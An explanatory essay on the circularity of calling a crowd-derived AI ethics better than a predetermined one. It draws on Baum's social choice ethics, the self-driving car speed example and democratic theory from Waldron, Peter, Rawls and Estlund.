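# The Circularity Problem in Judging a Crowd-Derived Ethics

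## Background: deriving an ethics from many people's views

Social choice is the process of deriving a group's decision from its members' views. Elections are the familiar example, and markets are another, since what people buy determines what firms make. The study of such procedures goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on voting, and the modern field mostly to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 book. Some writers propose applying these procedures to people's moral views to decide what a society, or a machine acting within one, ought to do.

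Someone has to decide how fast a self-driving car goes on an open road. A higher speed saves the passengers time but uses more energy, and the pollution mostly affects people outside the car. The risk researcher Seth Baum (2020) discusses this case in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* and cites a measured 13% difference in energy efficiency per mile between ways of programming such a car, which adds up to a great deal of energy over a worldwide fleet.

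The manufacturer's engineers could settle the matter themselves by deciding, for example, that the car should cause the least total harm, measuring a passenger's lost minute and a bystander's dirty air on the same scale. Baum calls this kind of ethics a predetermined ethical view, because its designers choose it before collecting anyone's opinions and keep it whatever those opinions turn out to be. If a survey then showed that nine in ten people wanted faster cars, the engineers would not change the standard. Such a view may still rest on years of argument. Baum's examples are maximising the welfare of all sentient beings and maximising the fitness of ecosystems.

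The engineers could instead collect many people's views about how to weigh speed against harm and then apply an aggregation rule, a method for turning many individual views or rankings into one collective result. Averaging the speeds that people name is an aggregation rule, and so is a majority vote between two settings. Social choice ethics, also Baum's term, is the view that the right ethics to act on is the one obtained by combining the ethical views of a society's members. Social choice theory, the formal study of how aggregation rules behave, does not make that moral claim. A theorist can prove results about majority voting without believing that majorities are right about speeding.

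### Top-down and bottom-up machines

Machine ethics, the attempt to build moral considerations into machines' decisions, has an older pair of terms for nearly the same contrast. Top-down designs start from a theory, bottom-up designs learn, and hybrids combine the two. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) credits this classification, the first high-level one in the field, to *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005).

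A year later, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) gave more detail in *Why Machine Ethics?* They described top-down design as encoding a particular ethical theory in software and using it to rank options by moral acceptability. They objected that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that an action's consequences continue without limit, so no computer can add them all up. Bottom-up strategies don't encode a theory. They include genetic algorithms (which breed and select variants of a program), learning algorithms and associative learning, and one model for them is how a child acquires a sense of morality. Allen and colleagues thought this might be the most practical route, though they remarked that the process is not very reliable in children either.

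A top-down car uses a formula to weigh travel time against harm, while a bottom-up car might learn its driving behavior from the records of thousands of drivers.

Only some bottom-up approaches count as social choice, and Baum limits the label to "certain instantiations". He means those described in a line he quotes from the 2005 paper, about attempts "to train or evolve agents whose behavior emulates morally praiseworthy human behavior". If a system learns from many people and ends up with one way of behaving, its behavior must be some combination of theirs. The training procedure is then the aggregation rule, even if the engineers never thought of it as a vote.

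Other bottom-up designs don't combine people's views. For example, programmers might evolve software agents in a simulated world and keep the ones that score well on a measure of cooperation that the programmers chose. Wallach (2007) raised this difficulty when he asked how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral" to such a system. Whoever writes that description sets a standard in advance, so a design can be bottom-up in its engineering and still serve a predetermined ethical view. Baum also counts extrapolated volition as social choice, because it too merges the views of many people. In this more ambitious proposal, a machine works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

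### Three reasons to ask the crowd

Why prefer the survey to the engineers? Baum finds three justifications, and they differ a good deal in what they promise.

The procedural justification is that people should have a say in what affects them, regardless of how good the result is. Residents of a street, for example, may claim a say in how fast driverless cars travel on it, even if a traffic engineer would choose a more sensible speed. Baum compares this justification to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, the originator of extrapolated volition, as applying it to AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else in how an AI is designed.

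The abstention justification is that some designers would rather not settle ethical questions themselves, whether out of humility or laziness. For example, a team that does not want to decide how much a bystander's lung health should count commissions a poll and programs the result. The team need not believe that the poll will produce a good answer. If it says that it is stepping aside because the public will judge better, it is giving a different justification.

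The wise-crowd justification is the claim that combining many people's views produces a better ethics than relying on one person or a few. Someone might argue that ten thousand drivers' answers will balance speed and harm better than one engineer's, because individual quirks cancel out. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2017) considered training a machine on large sets of human moral judgements. They listed the worry that such a machine would at best reach the present human level, but added that it might still do better than any individual, since voting removes individuals' errors.

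Of the three justifications, only the wise-crowd one makes a claim about the quality of results. A bad outcome doesn't refute a resident's claim to a say in the vote, and the designer who wanted to stay out of the decision still seems to have done so. But the person who praised the wisdom of ten thousand drivers made a prediction that can fail. Baum mentions one way it could. Pooling people's views corrects for bad preferences only if those preferences are uncommon, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the possibility that large parts of humanity have base or evil preferences.

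Baum's examples of a wise crowd are a market democracy that outperforms a communist dictatorship and an open scientific community that outperforms scientists working alone. Both are easier to judge than an ethics, because one can compare harvests or check a prediction against an experiment without first agreeing on how to weigh a passenger's time against a stranger's health.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

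To derive an ethics from many people's views, someone must first decide whose views count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation, and argues that each can greatly change the result.

The first question is who has standing, meaning whose views count. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants counts only their views, though they gain the most from going fast and other people get most of the pollution. Including all adults helps, but it still leaves out children under fifteen, who are about a quarter of living humans, and people not yet born, who will live with the pollution from today's cars. Nobody can survey the unborn, so a designer who wants to include them has to choose someone to speak for them and decide how much weight to give that person's views. A designer might also want to exclude violent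 psychopaths, which requires defining who they are, and Baum points out that ideas of madness have changed a great deal over the centuries.

Measuring people's ethical views is difficult because different methods can give different results. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from records of her driving will speed, but one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire about how she ought to drive will save energy. Either her driving or her answers could reasonably be taken to show her true view. The results may also depend on what a questionnaire asks. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues show an item in which a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring through her talk, and respondents rate the act on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". Asking what the woman should have done instead, or what the respondent would have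 done, might well produce a different picture of the same person.

Measurements of time preference, the weight that people give to later gains and losses compared with present ones, vary widely. Economists express time preference as a yearly discount rate. Someone who values $100 today and $120 in a year equally has a rate of 20%. At a rate *r*, a harm *t* years away counts 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* times as much as the same harm today. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the measured rates run from −6% to plus infinity. If pollution will hurt someone in fifty years, that harm counts about 22 times as much as the same harm today at a rate of −6%, about one-eighteenth as much at 6%, and not at all at an infinite rate.

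Part of this spread comes from what people were valuing, such as money in one study and health in another, but Baum attributes much of it to the researchers' measurement methods. No sensible designer would program either extreme, but the choice matters even in the middle of the range. The weight on that distant harm is eleven times as large at a rate of 1% as at 6%.

Aggregation remains even when everyone relevant has standing and every view is known exactly. Condorcet's old paradox fits the driving case well enough. Suppose three people rank three policies for the car:

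| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | Fast everywhere | Slow near homes | Slow everywhere |
| Parent | Slow near homes | Slow everywhere | Fast everywhere |
| Energy-saver | Slow everywhere | Fast everywhere | Slow near homes |

The energy-saver dislikes "slow near homes" because it requires repeated braking and speeding up. "Fast everywhere" beats "slow near homes", "slow near homes" beats "slow everywhere", and "slow everywhere" beats "fast everywhere", each by two votes to one. The majority preference is circular, with each policy losing to another. The designer needs a further rule to choose one, and different rules can pick different winners.

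Asking how strongly each person feels sometimes breaks the circle, but it requires the designer to compare strength of feeling between people, and some people hold values they refuse to trade at all. In Baum's example, one person thinks heavy pollution is categorically forbidden, and another thinks it is categorically forbidden to tell people how to drive. A machine that took both views literally would have to give infinite weight to two opposing values. The designer can cap the weights, but that misrepresents both people's views.

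Designers can also adopt an aggregation rule without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from each exchange with Twitter users, so the people who wrote to it most often had the most influence. They taught it obscenities. Baum sees no sign that Microsoft thought of Tay as an exercise in bottom-up ethics, but in effect it let people vote as often as they liked. He thinks one vote per person might have worked better.

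### Why the crowd cannot make these decisions too

One reply is to let the people decide all this as well. They could vote on who votes and how to count the votes, and a capable enough machine could work out the fairest arrangement from what people say they want.

Baum answers with the history of voting rights. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. The electorate did change its own membership, but women stayed out for as long as most of the men in it were opposed. A vote on who has standing requires an initial set of voters. The other two decisions have the same problem. Asking people how they want their views measured already measures their views in one particular way, and a ballot on aggregation rules needs a rule for counting the ballots. A process can revise its starting point, but somebody outside the process has to supply the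 first version, and the revisions depend on it.

How much this matters depends on how far people disagree. If everyone holds the same view, there are no differences to aggregate, as Baum grants, and the choice of whose views to count matters less. But people plainly disagree about how to weigh speed against harm. Baum concludes that the abstention justification fails outright, because a designer who commissions a poll has already made large ethical decisions in setting it up. The procedural justification survives in a weaker form, since asking the public reduces how much the designers impose but does not eliminate it. He suggests that the choice between social choice ethics and a predetermined view can matter less than these prior questions, because a car that counts future generations may drive gently under either.

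He mostly sets aside the wise-crowd justification as an empirical claim beyond the scope of his paper. But that justification is the one that would give an engineer a reason to expect a better car from the survey than from her own judgement. Suppose she runs the survey, with decent answers to all three questions, and it gives a different speed from the one she would have chosen. By what standard would the crowd's ethics be better?

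## Why calling the crowd's result better needs an outside standard

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggest that a machine that combines many people's moral views could turn out to judge better than any one of them. One possible reason they give is that a single person's idiosyncratic mistakes get "washed out in the aggregate". They also hope that machine learning will find general moral principles that people had not noticed, which people could then use to improve their intuitions.

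Using the words "mistakes" and "improve" requires a standard to measure against. Suppose ten people say how fast a car should drive past a school. Nine say about 50 kilometres an hour and the tenth says 30. The median is about 50, so the 30 drops out. The same calculation removes an error if 50 is the right speed, but removes the right answer if the tenth person was the only one who thought about children crossing.

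Human labels don't settle this either. Conitzer and colleagues would train their system on actions that people have judged right or wrong, but they expect the finished system may disagree with some of those judgements. Somebody then has to decide whether the person or the system was wrong.

Their paper also describes a more modest aim for cases where people disagree. They write that a moral AI system may not need to give one true answer, and that it may be enough to know how much different groups value different things. A designer could adopt that aim without calling the combined view better.

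### Baum's argument in steps

Baum does not cite their paper, but his argument applies to it directly. Baum makes the argument in a few sentences, which come to this:

1. To call a crowd's ethics better than one person's, you need an evaluative standard, meaning whatever you use to say that one result is better than another.
2. The standard comes either from the crowd's combined views or from somewhere else.
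3. If it comes from the crowd's combined views, the claim assumes what it set out to show.
4. If it comes from somewhere else, it is a predetermined ethical view.
5. So anyone who calls the crowd's ethics better is relying on a predetermined ethical view.

Step 4 needs the most scrutiny. Baum first describes the wise-crowd justification as a claim that the results are better by "some neutral standard", and then concludes that the standard must be a predetermined ethical view. The two aren't obviously the same, because people on every side of a dispute could accept a neutral standard, while many of them might reject the designers' predetermined view. Step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because a crowd holds many views and someone could test one of them against another.

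### Two circles

Step 3 covers two different mistakes. One is about the meaning of "better", and the other is about evidence.

In the definitional circle, "better" just means "approved by the combined views", so the crowd's speed limit is the best one whatever number the poll produces. The engineer could equally define "better" as "approved by the engineer", and a dictator could do the same. Each one's speed limit would then be best by their own definition, so the definitions give no reason to choose one over another.

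A random sample of a thousand drivers will usually predict what the whole country thinks more accurately than one engineer's guess. Statisticians can test this, but an accurate prediction of what people think is no reason to believe that they are right.

People who avoid the definitional circle still face the evidential one. They accept a procedure-independent standard, meaning one that does not depend on which result the procedure produced. They think there is a right way to weigh speed against harm and that the crowd could miss it, but they have difficulty finding out whether it did.

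Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, calls this the "fundamental problem of evaluation". He criticizes epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is justified at least partly by its tendency to reach correct decisions. He argues that epistemic democrats can't know that a decision was correct without knowing that the election was reliable, and can't check that the election was reliable without knowing that the decision was correct.

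Williams takes the problem from the philosophy of science, where Hasok Chang and Julian Reiss have discussed it for measurement. A chemist who wants to know the temperature of some water needs an accurate thermometer, but to check the thermometer, she needs water whose temperature she already knows. This is circular unless she has an independent way to learn either the water's temperature or the thermometer's accuracy.

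Checking whether voters were informed, sincere and independent, instead of judging their result, does not remove the need for an outside standard. Williams tries this approach on the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann had suggested that campaign lies may have led voters to the wrong decision. Williams agrees that widely believed lies are a reason to doubt a referendum. But these lies may have changed few votes, or voters may have chosen correctly in spite of them. The lies may even have pushed mistaken voters towards the right answer. To find out which of these happened, one would already have to know whether leaving was right.

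### One hundred cases and two answer keys

An invented example shows how much a comparison between a crowd and experts depends on the standard. A crowd and a panel of experts each judge 100 driving cases, choosing in each between driving fast, at a moderate speed or slowly. Two philosophers then each write an answer key. In the welfare key, the right option is the one with the greatest total benefit after subtracting harms. In the rights key, no option is acceptable if it seriously harms someone who hasn't agreed to it, however much others gain.

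The keys agree on 70 cases and differ on 30. One of the 30 concerns a road that runs past a single house. Driving fast saves two thousand commuters a minute each and makes the resident's asthma much worse. The right answer is "fast" under the welfare key and "slow" under the rights key.

| | Correct on the 70 agreed cases | Disputed cases matching the welfare key | Disputed cases matching the rights key | Disputed cases matching neither | Total by welfare key | Total by rights key |
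|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 65 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Panel | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 85 |

The crowd is wiser by the welfare key, scoring 90 to the panel's 80, but the panel is wiser by the rights key, scoring 85 to the crowd's 70. The judgements are the same in both markings. If the crowd's own majority verdicts served as the key, the crowd would score 100 by definition, so the test would again be circular.

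If the engineer is unsure which key is right, she still has to judge how likely each one is. Suppose she gives the welfare key a probability *p* of being right and the rights key 1 − *p*. The crowd's expected score is 90*p* + 70(1 − *p*), or 70 + 20*p*. The panel's is 80*p* + 85(1 − *p*), or 85 − 5*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.6, so she should trust the crowd over the panel only if she is more than 60% confident in the welfare key. Her value for *p* is an ethical judgement too, and she has to make it before she can call the crowd wise.

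### What happens to the promise not to impose an ethics

People who want to poll the public often justify it on both procedural and wise-crowd grounds. Baum sees a tension between the two, because the wise-crowd justification needs a predetermined ethical view, which the procedural one is meant to avoid.

In the example, the two reasons for polling lead to different decisions. Suppose the engineer accepts the rights key. She should cancel the poll and hire the panel if she was polling people because they are wise, but a score of 70 gives her no reason to cancel if she was polling them because they have a right to a say in how cars drive past their homes. An advocate who uses both reasons ought to be able to say what she would do if they conflicted.

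The empirical claim that Baum leaves untested is therefore that asking a large crowd will tend to produce better results by the standard of some ethical view chosen in advance. Even if this is true, he adds, designers still have to decide which view to use. The example also suggests that the claim can be true for one ethics and false for another, so evidence that crowds do well by a welfare standard would not reassure someone who cares mainly about rights.

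Designers can also bring in an outside standard before anyone counts a vote. Baum considers designers who choose whichever way of measuring people's views they expect to give the better result. He compares this to a "nudge", such as making people organ donors unless they opt out. To choose between the driving record and the questionnaire of the environmentalist who drives fast, the designer would have to ask whether it is better for her to save time or energy, a question the poll was supposed to let the designer avoid.

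### How far the argument reaches

A defender of the crowd has several replies to Baum, and some of them are good.

A standard can select a method without dictating each decision. A heart patient may choose a surgeon by her patients' survival rates and then leave every decision during the operation to her. The engineer could likewise adopt the welfare key, find that the crowd scores 90 on a hundred cases she has worked out, and follow the crowd in thousands of cases nobody has time to work out. The crowd may know things she doesn't, such as what a noisy road does to the people who live on it.

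This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a designer with a standard has no use for a crowd, but it leaves the standard in place. The designer trusts the crowd because it scores well on welfare, and she would have to switch to the panel if the panel scored higher. She has still imposed welfare as the aim, even if she never decides a case herself.

Another reply is that checking a method against known answers in some cases may justify trusting it in others. Chemists check thermometers at fixed points such as the boiling point of water, and David Estlund proposes checking democracy in a similar way, using disasters such as war and famine as the fixed points. Williams objects that a thermometer can be right at the boiling point and wrong elsewhere, because impure mercury may expand unevenly. Similarly, voters might take care when famine threatens but be careless about everything else.

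The invented scores show the same problem. A tester who used only the 70 agreed cases would choose the panel, which leads there by 70 to 65. That choice is wrong by the welfare key, which scores the crowd higher over all 100 cases. Agreed cases are a biased sample because they may lack whatever makes the other cases hard. Williams similarly warns that a group that answers factual questions correctly may still get questions of justice wrong, since even experts who agree on the facts often differ in their values. So the reply works when the easy and hard cases require the same ability, such as estimating how much pollution a car produces, but fails when the hard cases depend on how to weigh a harm against a right.

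A standard that assumes very little, or that nearly everyone shares, might hardly count as imposed. Williams discusses one such attempt by William Berger and Adam Sales, who chose economic growth because almost all American voters want it. In their model of presidential elections since 1980, more often than not voters picked the candidate who was better for growth. If voters had judged the economy at random, the popular vote would have gone the other way in at least five elections.

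Williams accepts for the sake of argument that voters are good at choosing pro-growth candidates, but denies that this makes them good at choosing justly. In some elections, other considerations outweigh growth. In others, the pro-growth candidate is the right choice for unrelated reasons, so people who voted on the economy were right by luck. A thin standard like growth is easy to agree on because it leaves a lot out, so a result can meet it and still be bad in every respect it omits.

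It is also unclear why wide agreement on the standard should matter. If the standard has authority because most people accept it, it is another combined view, and we can still ask what makes that view right. If its authority comes from being correct, the agreement is convenient but doesn't justify the standard.

Testing a crowd by its own general convictions can still reveal a failure. Suppose nine in ten people hold that a car should never put children at greater risk to save adults a few minutes, but the speeds they choose in a poll do exactly that. The crowd has failed by its own standard, which the definitional circle would make impossible, so this reply exposes a real gap in Baum's step 2. But the test only measures whether a crowd's views are consistent with each other, so a crowd with consistently bad views would pass.

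The last reply is that everyone else faces the same circularity. The panel scores 85 only by the rights key, and an engineer who judges her predetermined view by itself will always find it excellent. Williams says the problem of evaluation is as serious for epistocrats, who favour rule by the knowledgeable, as for democrats. Baum similarly concedes that a predetermined view needs its own justification, and he thinks providing one may not be much different from justifying choices about standing, measurement and aggregation.

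This reply defeats any argument that uses the circle to favor experts. But it doesn't support the wise-crowd justification, because it shows only that neither side can prove it is better. A defender of the crowd might then turn to the procedural justification, and some political philosophers have defended democracy in roughly this way.

### Judging results when people disagree about them

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has long argued that a society should not choose its political procedures by their results when its members disagree about which results are good. In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2012) describes an exchange between Waldron and the political theorist Charles Beitz. Beitz had argued that a fair vote alone doesn't guarantee that people are treated with equal respect, because equal respect depends partly on what happens to them. Waldron replied that even if most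 people accept this, a society cannot use it as a test, because its members disagree about which outcomes are respectful.

*The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) describes the setting for this argument most fully. Judicial review is the power of courts to override an elected legislature's laws. Waldron imagines a society with a working legislature, working courts and a sincere commitment to individual rights, whose members still disagree about what those rights require. His examples include abortion, affirmative action and the rights of criminal suspects. Two people can both care deeply about free speech and regard racist hate speech as a central case of it rather than a marginal one, yet disagree about whether to ban such speech.

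That is a serious problem for the hope of a widely shared standard. Agreement on the words "free speech" doesn't give people a shared way to tell which answers are right, and more agreement on general principles might not either. Waldron also points out that judges disagree about rights just as legislators do, and that a divided court usually decides by simple majority vote. If a society turns to a panel because it distrusts voting, the panel may still have to decide by a vote.

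*In Defense of Judicial Review* quotes Waldron's verdict that the reasons about outcomes are "at best inconclusive", while those about process are "quite one-sided" against the courts. It objects that someone committed to rights must also show that courts don't protect them so much better as to make up for the loss of a fair say. The objection is reasonable, but showing how well courts protect rights requires an account of which rights people have, and the society disagrees about that.

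Ingham (2013), in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, asks whether epistemic democrats can avoid taking sides in this way. They want to show that democracies tend to reach reasonable outcomes without assuming any narrow and controversial view of what those outcomes should be. Ingham compares this aim to justifying a research design, which should be done without assuming the hypothesis being tested.

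The comparison is helpful up to a point. Researchers can defend a drug trial without assuming that the drug works, because they can explain in advance why comparing two randomly chosen groups would reveal an effect. But they also have to agree on what to count, such as deaths within a year, and in the driving cases people disagree about that. A good study might show which group gets more answers right by a given answer key, but the philosophers would still disagree about which answers the key should contain.

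The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks political theorists make too much of disagreement. In *Bad Arguments for Democracy #2*, published on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he criticizes the argument that because people disagree about justice, nobody may judge political outcomes by an external standard, and so only democracy can settle matters fairly. He says neither step follows. A question may have a right answer even when people disagree about it, and even if fairness were all that mattered, flipping a coin would be fairer than any realistic election.

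Brennan imagines a referendum on whether the mathematician Alan Turing may have consensual sex with another man, in which 85% vote no. Brennan argues that Turing's rights do not disappear and that the voters owe him an apology. This is a strong case against the definitional circle, because if "right" meant "approved by the majority", Turing would have no complaint as long as the vote count was correct.

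Brennan's argument is less effective against Waldron. Brennan calls the denial of external standards a form of moral relativism, but Waldron explicitly says that disagreement is compatible with there being a truth about rights. Waldron worries about using that truth in society's name when nobody can establish it to everyone's satisfaction. The 85% in the referendum presumably also think they have the right standard. Brennan shows that a majority can be wrong, which any meaningful claim about a wise crowd has to allow, but he doesn't provide a method for identifying its errors that the majority would have to accept.

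Valentini (2010) argues that whether disagreement favours judging procedures apart from their results depends on the kind of disagreement. When people have only what she calls thin reasonable disagreement about justice, she says, democracy should have no more than instrumental value for them. On that view, they would need a standard for judging what democracy achieves.

Given this dispute, the engineer can use an answer key to satisfy herself that the crowd is wise, as long as she is honest about having chosen the key. But she can't offer the resulting score as a reason to people who reject the key, and they are often the people she most needs to persuade in a public decision.

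### When someone changes the crowd

People can change what a crowd thinks or who is in it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys the ways of doing so. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that alters society's combined values so that the social choice comes out more as the actor wants. This definition includes both propaganda and teaching ethics. Baum thinks ethics teaching is generally good, so he needs some way to tell good manipulation from bad.

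A crowd cannot supply the standard for judging whether it has been manipulated, because manipulation changes the crowd's views. Suppose 600 people in a town want slow cars and 400 want fast ones. A carmaker's advertising campaign changes 150 minds, and now 550 want fast cars. If the test of a campaign is whether it led to the speed that most people favour, the campaign was bad by the town's old views and good by its new ones. A series of lectures on road deaths could then shift 150 people back, and the lectures too would be bad by the old views and good by the new ones. Preferring either the lectures or the advertisements requires a standard that neither has changed, perhaps a rule against deceiving people.

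In Baum's most extreme case, an AI system follows the combined values of everyone now alive, so someone can change its ethics by murdering the people who disagree with him. Baum imagines one country that builds a powerful system like this while a second invests in weapons. The second country kills everyone in the first, and the system then follows the survivors' values. His historical example is the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. Because genocide has reduced their numbers, a system that surveys today's population gives less weight to those concerns than it otherwise would.

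He suggests three tests for judging a manipulation. The first is whether the existing social choice process supports or opposes it, for instance through the law. The second is whether it gives the process better or worse rules for standing (whose views should count), measurement and aggregation. The third applies an ethical theory other than social choice. Giving women the vote passes the second test if one accepts that rules which include women are better. But killing voters is neutral on that test if only living adults have standing, because the dead no longer count.

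Killing voters fails the legal test wherever a society has outlawed murder through a social choice process. In an authoritarian country whose laws did not come from such a process, only the outside ethical theory gives grounds for condemning the killing. Baum takes this as a reason AI ethics should not rely exclusively on social choice.

Baum considers a hybrid design in which the machine would mainly aim to maximise total experienced utility, roughly how well everyone's life feels to them, and would follow the public's combined views wherever that does not significantly reduce the total. This would give people considerable influence while limiting the damage from a manipulated vote, but somebody would have to choose the theory of utility without a vote. Baum notes that an outside theory can also be manipulated, because designers can write it to suit themselves, and someone could influence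 a machine that maximises experience by altering how much different beings are able to feel.

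## Judging the procedure instead of the result

An advocate of polling who can't find a standard that everyone accepts could stop claiming that the crowd's ethics is better than the engineer's, and claim only that it is acceptable because people reached it in a proper way. Philosophers call this view pure proceduralism if it allows no further test of the result. It avoids the circularity by giving up the wise-crowd justification. But the engineer still needs a reason to hold a poll and a way to count the answers.

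### A cake, a trial and a series of bets

The word "pure" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). He sorts procedures by whether people can recognise a just result without looking at how it came about, and whether the procedure is sure to produce it.

Suppose several people are dividing a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If one person cuts and must take the last piece, he will cut equally, because otherwise the others will leave him the smallest slice. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. There is a standard for the result that doesn't depend on the procedure, and the procedure guarantees that the result meets it. Rawls thinks such cases are rare in practice.

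A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules always achieves this. A court can follow every rule carefully and still convict an innocent man.

Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice. If people make a series of bets voluntarily, without cheating, and with an expected gain of zero on each bet, any resulting division of the money is fair, and there was no fair division to aim at beforehand.

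Under the wise-crowd justification, a poll about driving speeds is, like a trial, a fallible way to find an answer whose correctness doesn't depend on the procedure. Rawls puts utilitarians in the same position, because they can judge any distribution by how much satisfaction it produces. A pure proceduralist treats the poll more like the bets. If the residents voted fairly for 40 kilometres an hour, then 40 is acceptable, and 50 would have been acceptable if they had voted fairly for that instead.

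Rawls attaches two conditions to this idea, and both make it hard to apply to a machine. One is that people must actually carry out the procedure. Almost any division of money could have resulted from fair bets, so if that possibility were enough to make a division fair, a thief could use it to defend his takings. By the same reasoning, an engineer who predicts how the residents would have voted can't claim that her result has the fairness of a vote, even if her prediction is perfect. She would have to defend the prediction on other grounds, perhaps as a good guide to what is best for the residents, and then she would again need a standard for judging the result.

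The background conditions also have to be just. A bet is not fair if one player joined because a creditor threatened him. For a whole society, Rawls says, the required procedure exists only where the constitution and economic institutions are already just, which he judges by his own principles of justice. These cover equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and inequalities that benefit the worst off. He adds that the outcome is just "at least so long as it is within a certain range". So even the theory that gave pure proceduralism its name depends on a good deal of ethics settled before the procedure begins.

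### Decisions on which nobody has authority

A vote on road speeds differs from a bet because people argue about it first and have reasons for what they want. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter (2008) tries to explain the value of this debate without assuming that there is a correct decision. On her account, a democratic decision is legitimate, meaning that it binds people, if the process that produced it is politically and epistemically fair.

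Political fairness requires equal opportunities to take part. Epistemic fairness concerns how people treat each other's claims to know something, and Peter suggests borrowing its conditions from the philosopher of science Helen Longino. There should be recognised public places for criticism, and people on both sides should respond to it. They should argue by public standards, which they can also question. Wealth or social position shouldn't make anyone's claims more credible. These conditions can be applied to the driving case without assuming a correct speed. Residents could challenge the carmaker's pollution figures at an open meeting, the carmaker would have to answer, and the size of the company wouldn't count in its favour.

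Peter gives two reasons for leaving the correct speed out. First, people disagree about what is good, with good reasons on several sides, and she thinks respecting them as agents means letting them take part in judging the alternatives. A benevolent planner who gave them excellent roads without asking would be treating them only as people whose welfare can go up or down. Second, people use public debate to work out what their problems are and which solutions exist. If the vote is supposed to reveal a correct answer, those who keep objecting afterwards look mistaken, but Peter thinks a society often discovers what it has misunderstood through their objections.

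Peter narrows the claim in a later chapter, *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy* (2016). She describes a town that is deciding whether to build a bridge, where the only open question is whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer can find out, so it would be redundant, and perhaps crazy, for the townspeople to vote on it. From this case Peter draws what she calls the authority dilemma. If somebody has the standing to say which decision is correct, people who care about correctness should follow that person, and then the decision isn't democratic. If they still vote, they need some reason other than correctness.

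Peter then describes a proposed minimum wage. Experts, politicians, journalists and families disagree about whether it would significantly raise unemployment. Everyone has looked at the evidence, and nobody can show that the other side made a mistake. These people are epistemic peers, meaning that each takes the other to be equally likely to be wrong. Peter follows the majority view among philosophers of disagreement that such peers should become less confident and move towards each other. She adds that they owe each other this response even when it makes their beliefs less accurate. She argues that no one has authority on such questions apart from the procedure, and that this is an epistemic reason to decide them democratically.

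This is a change from 2008, when she dismissed the focus on correctness as misleading. In the later chapter, belief still aims at accuracy, so discussion has the same structure as Rawls's trial. Only the legitimacy of the final decision depends purely on the procedure.

Hannon argues in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* that the dilemma fails. One weak point is that somebody, like the heart patient choosing a surgeon, could know that votes are reliable on some kind of question without knowing how the next vote should go.

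For the driverless car, Peter's account suggests a sensible division of labour. How much a car pollutes at 60 kilometres an hour is a question like the one about the bridge, and the engineer should measure it. Nobody has the same authority over how to weigh a commuter's time against a resident's asthma. But somebody has to decide which questions experts can settle. A convinced utilitarian will say that the second question also has an answer and that she knows how to find it. Telling her that she is only one peer among many rejects her claim before the debate begins.

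### Voters as judges

Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, tries to keep the appeal of the wise crowd without a standard of correctness. She starts from three elements that the philosopher Joshua Cohen set out in 1986. The first is an independent standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice. The second is that voters express beliefs about what that standard requires, rather than what they want for themselves. The third is that voters adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

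Schwartzberg drops the independent standard and keeps the rest. Like Waldron, she points to disagreement about justice. She adds that people who disagree about which outcomes are just can't pick the procedure most likely to produce a just one, and that if they did know the right answer, they could enact it directly. In her model, which she calls judgment democracy, citizens are still judges, but she doesn't specify what they must judge, which could be the common good or their own interests. Institutions should help them refine their judgements through public debate and combine them in a way that limits instability and doesn't unduly favour one set of judgements.

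This model requires much less proof than a theory of wise crowds, because nobody has to estimate how often voters are right about asthma and commuting. But "refine" still needs a standard, just as "improve" did. If the residents want faster cars after a month of meetings, people on both sides might accept a modest test, such as whether the residents know more of the relevant facts. But that would test what the residents now think, and both sides would have to agree on which facts are relevant.

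### Why not flip a coin?

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund questions the defense of voting as fair. When two groups want different things, flipping a coin is as fair as a procedure can be. If people think a coin is the wrong way to decide, they must want something besides fairness, and Estlund suspects they want a procedure that is good at finding better answers.

Estlund uses what he calls a Post-Deliberative Coin Flip to answer a possible reply, that democracy involves discussion as well as voting. Citizens debate for as long as they like and everyone gets a fair hearing. Then, instead of voting, they hold a random draw in which every option that still has at least one supporter gets the same chance. Nothing about this is unfair, and Estlund remarks that in one way it looks fairer than voting, because nobody's view suffers from being unpopular. So a person who values only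 fair discussion and a fair decision has no reason to prefer the vote.

Others say that good discussion recognises good reasons, and that this makes its results rational in a purely procedural sense. Estlund thinks this position isn't purely procedural, because if the procedure favours the better reasons, something other than being favoured must make them better. He counts even "what people would agree to in an ideal discussion" as a procedure-independent standard, because it doesn't depend on the discussion they actually had. In his own view, a legitimate procedure must be fair, and it must be possible to hold, in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept, that it is the best at finding correct decisions among the procedures that do better than chance.

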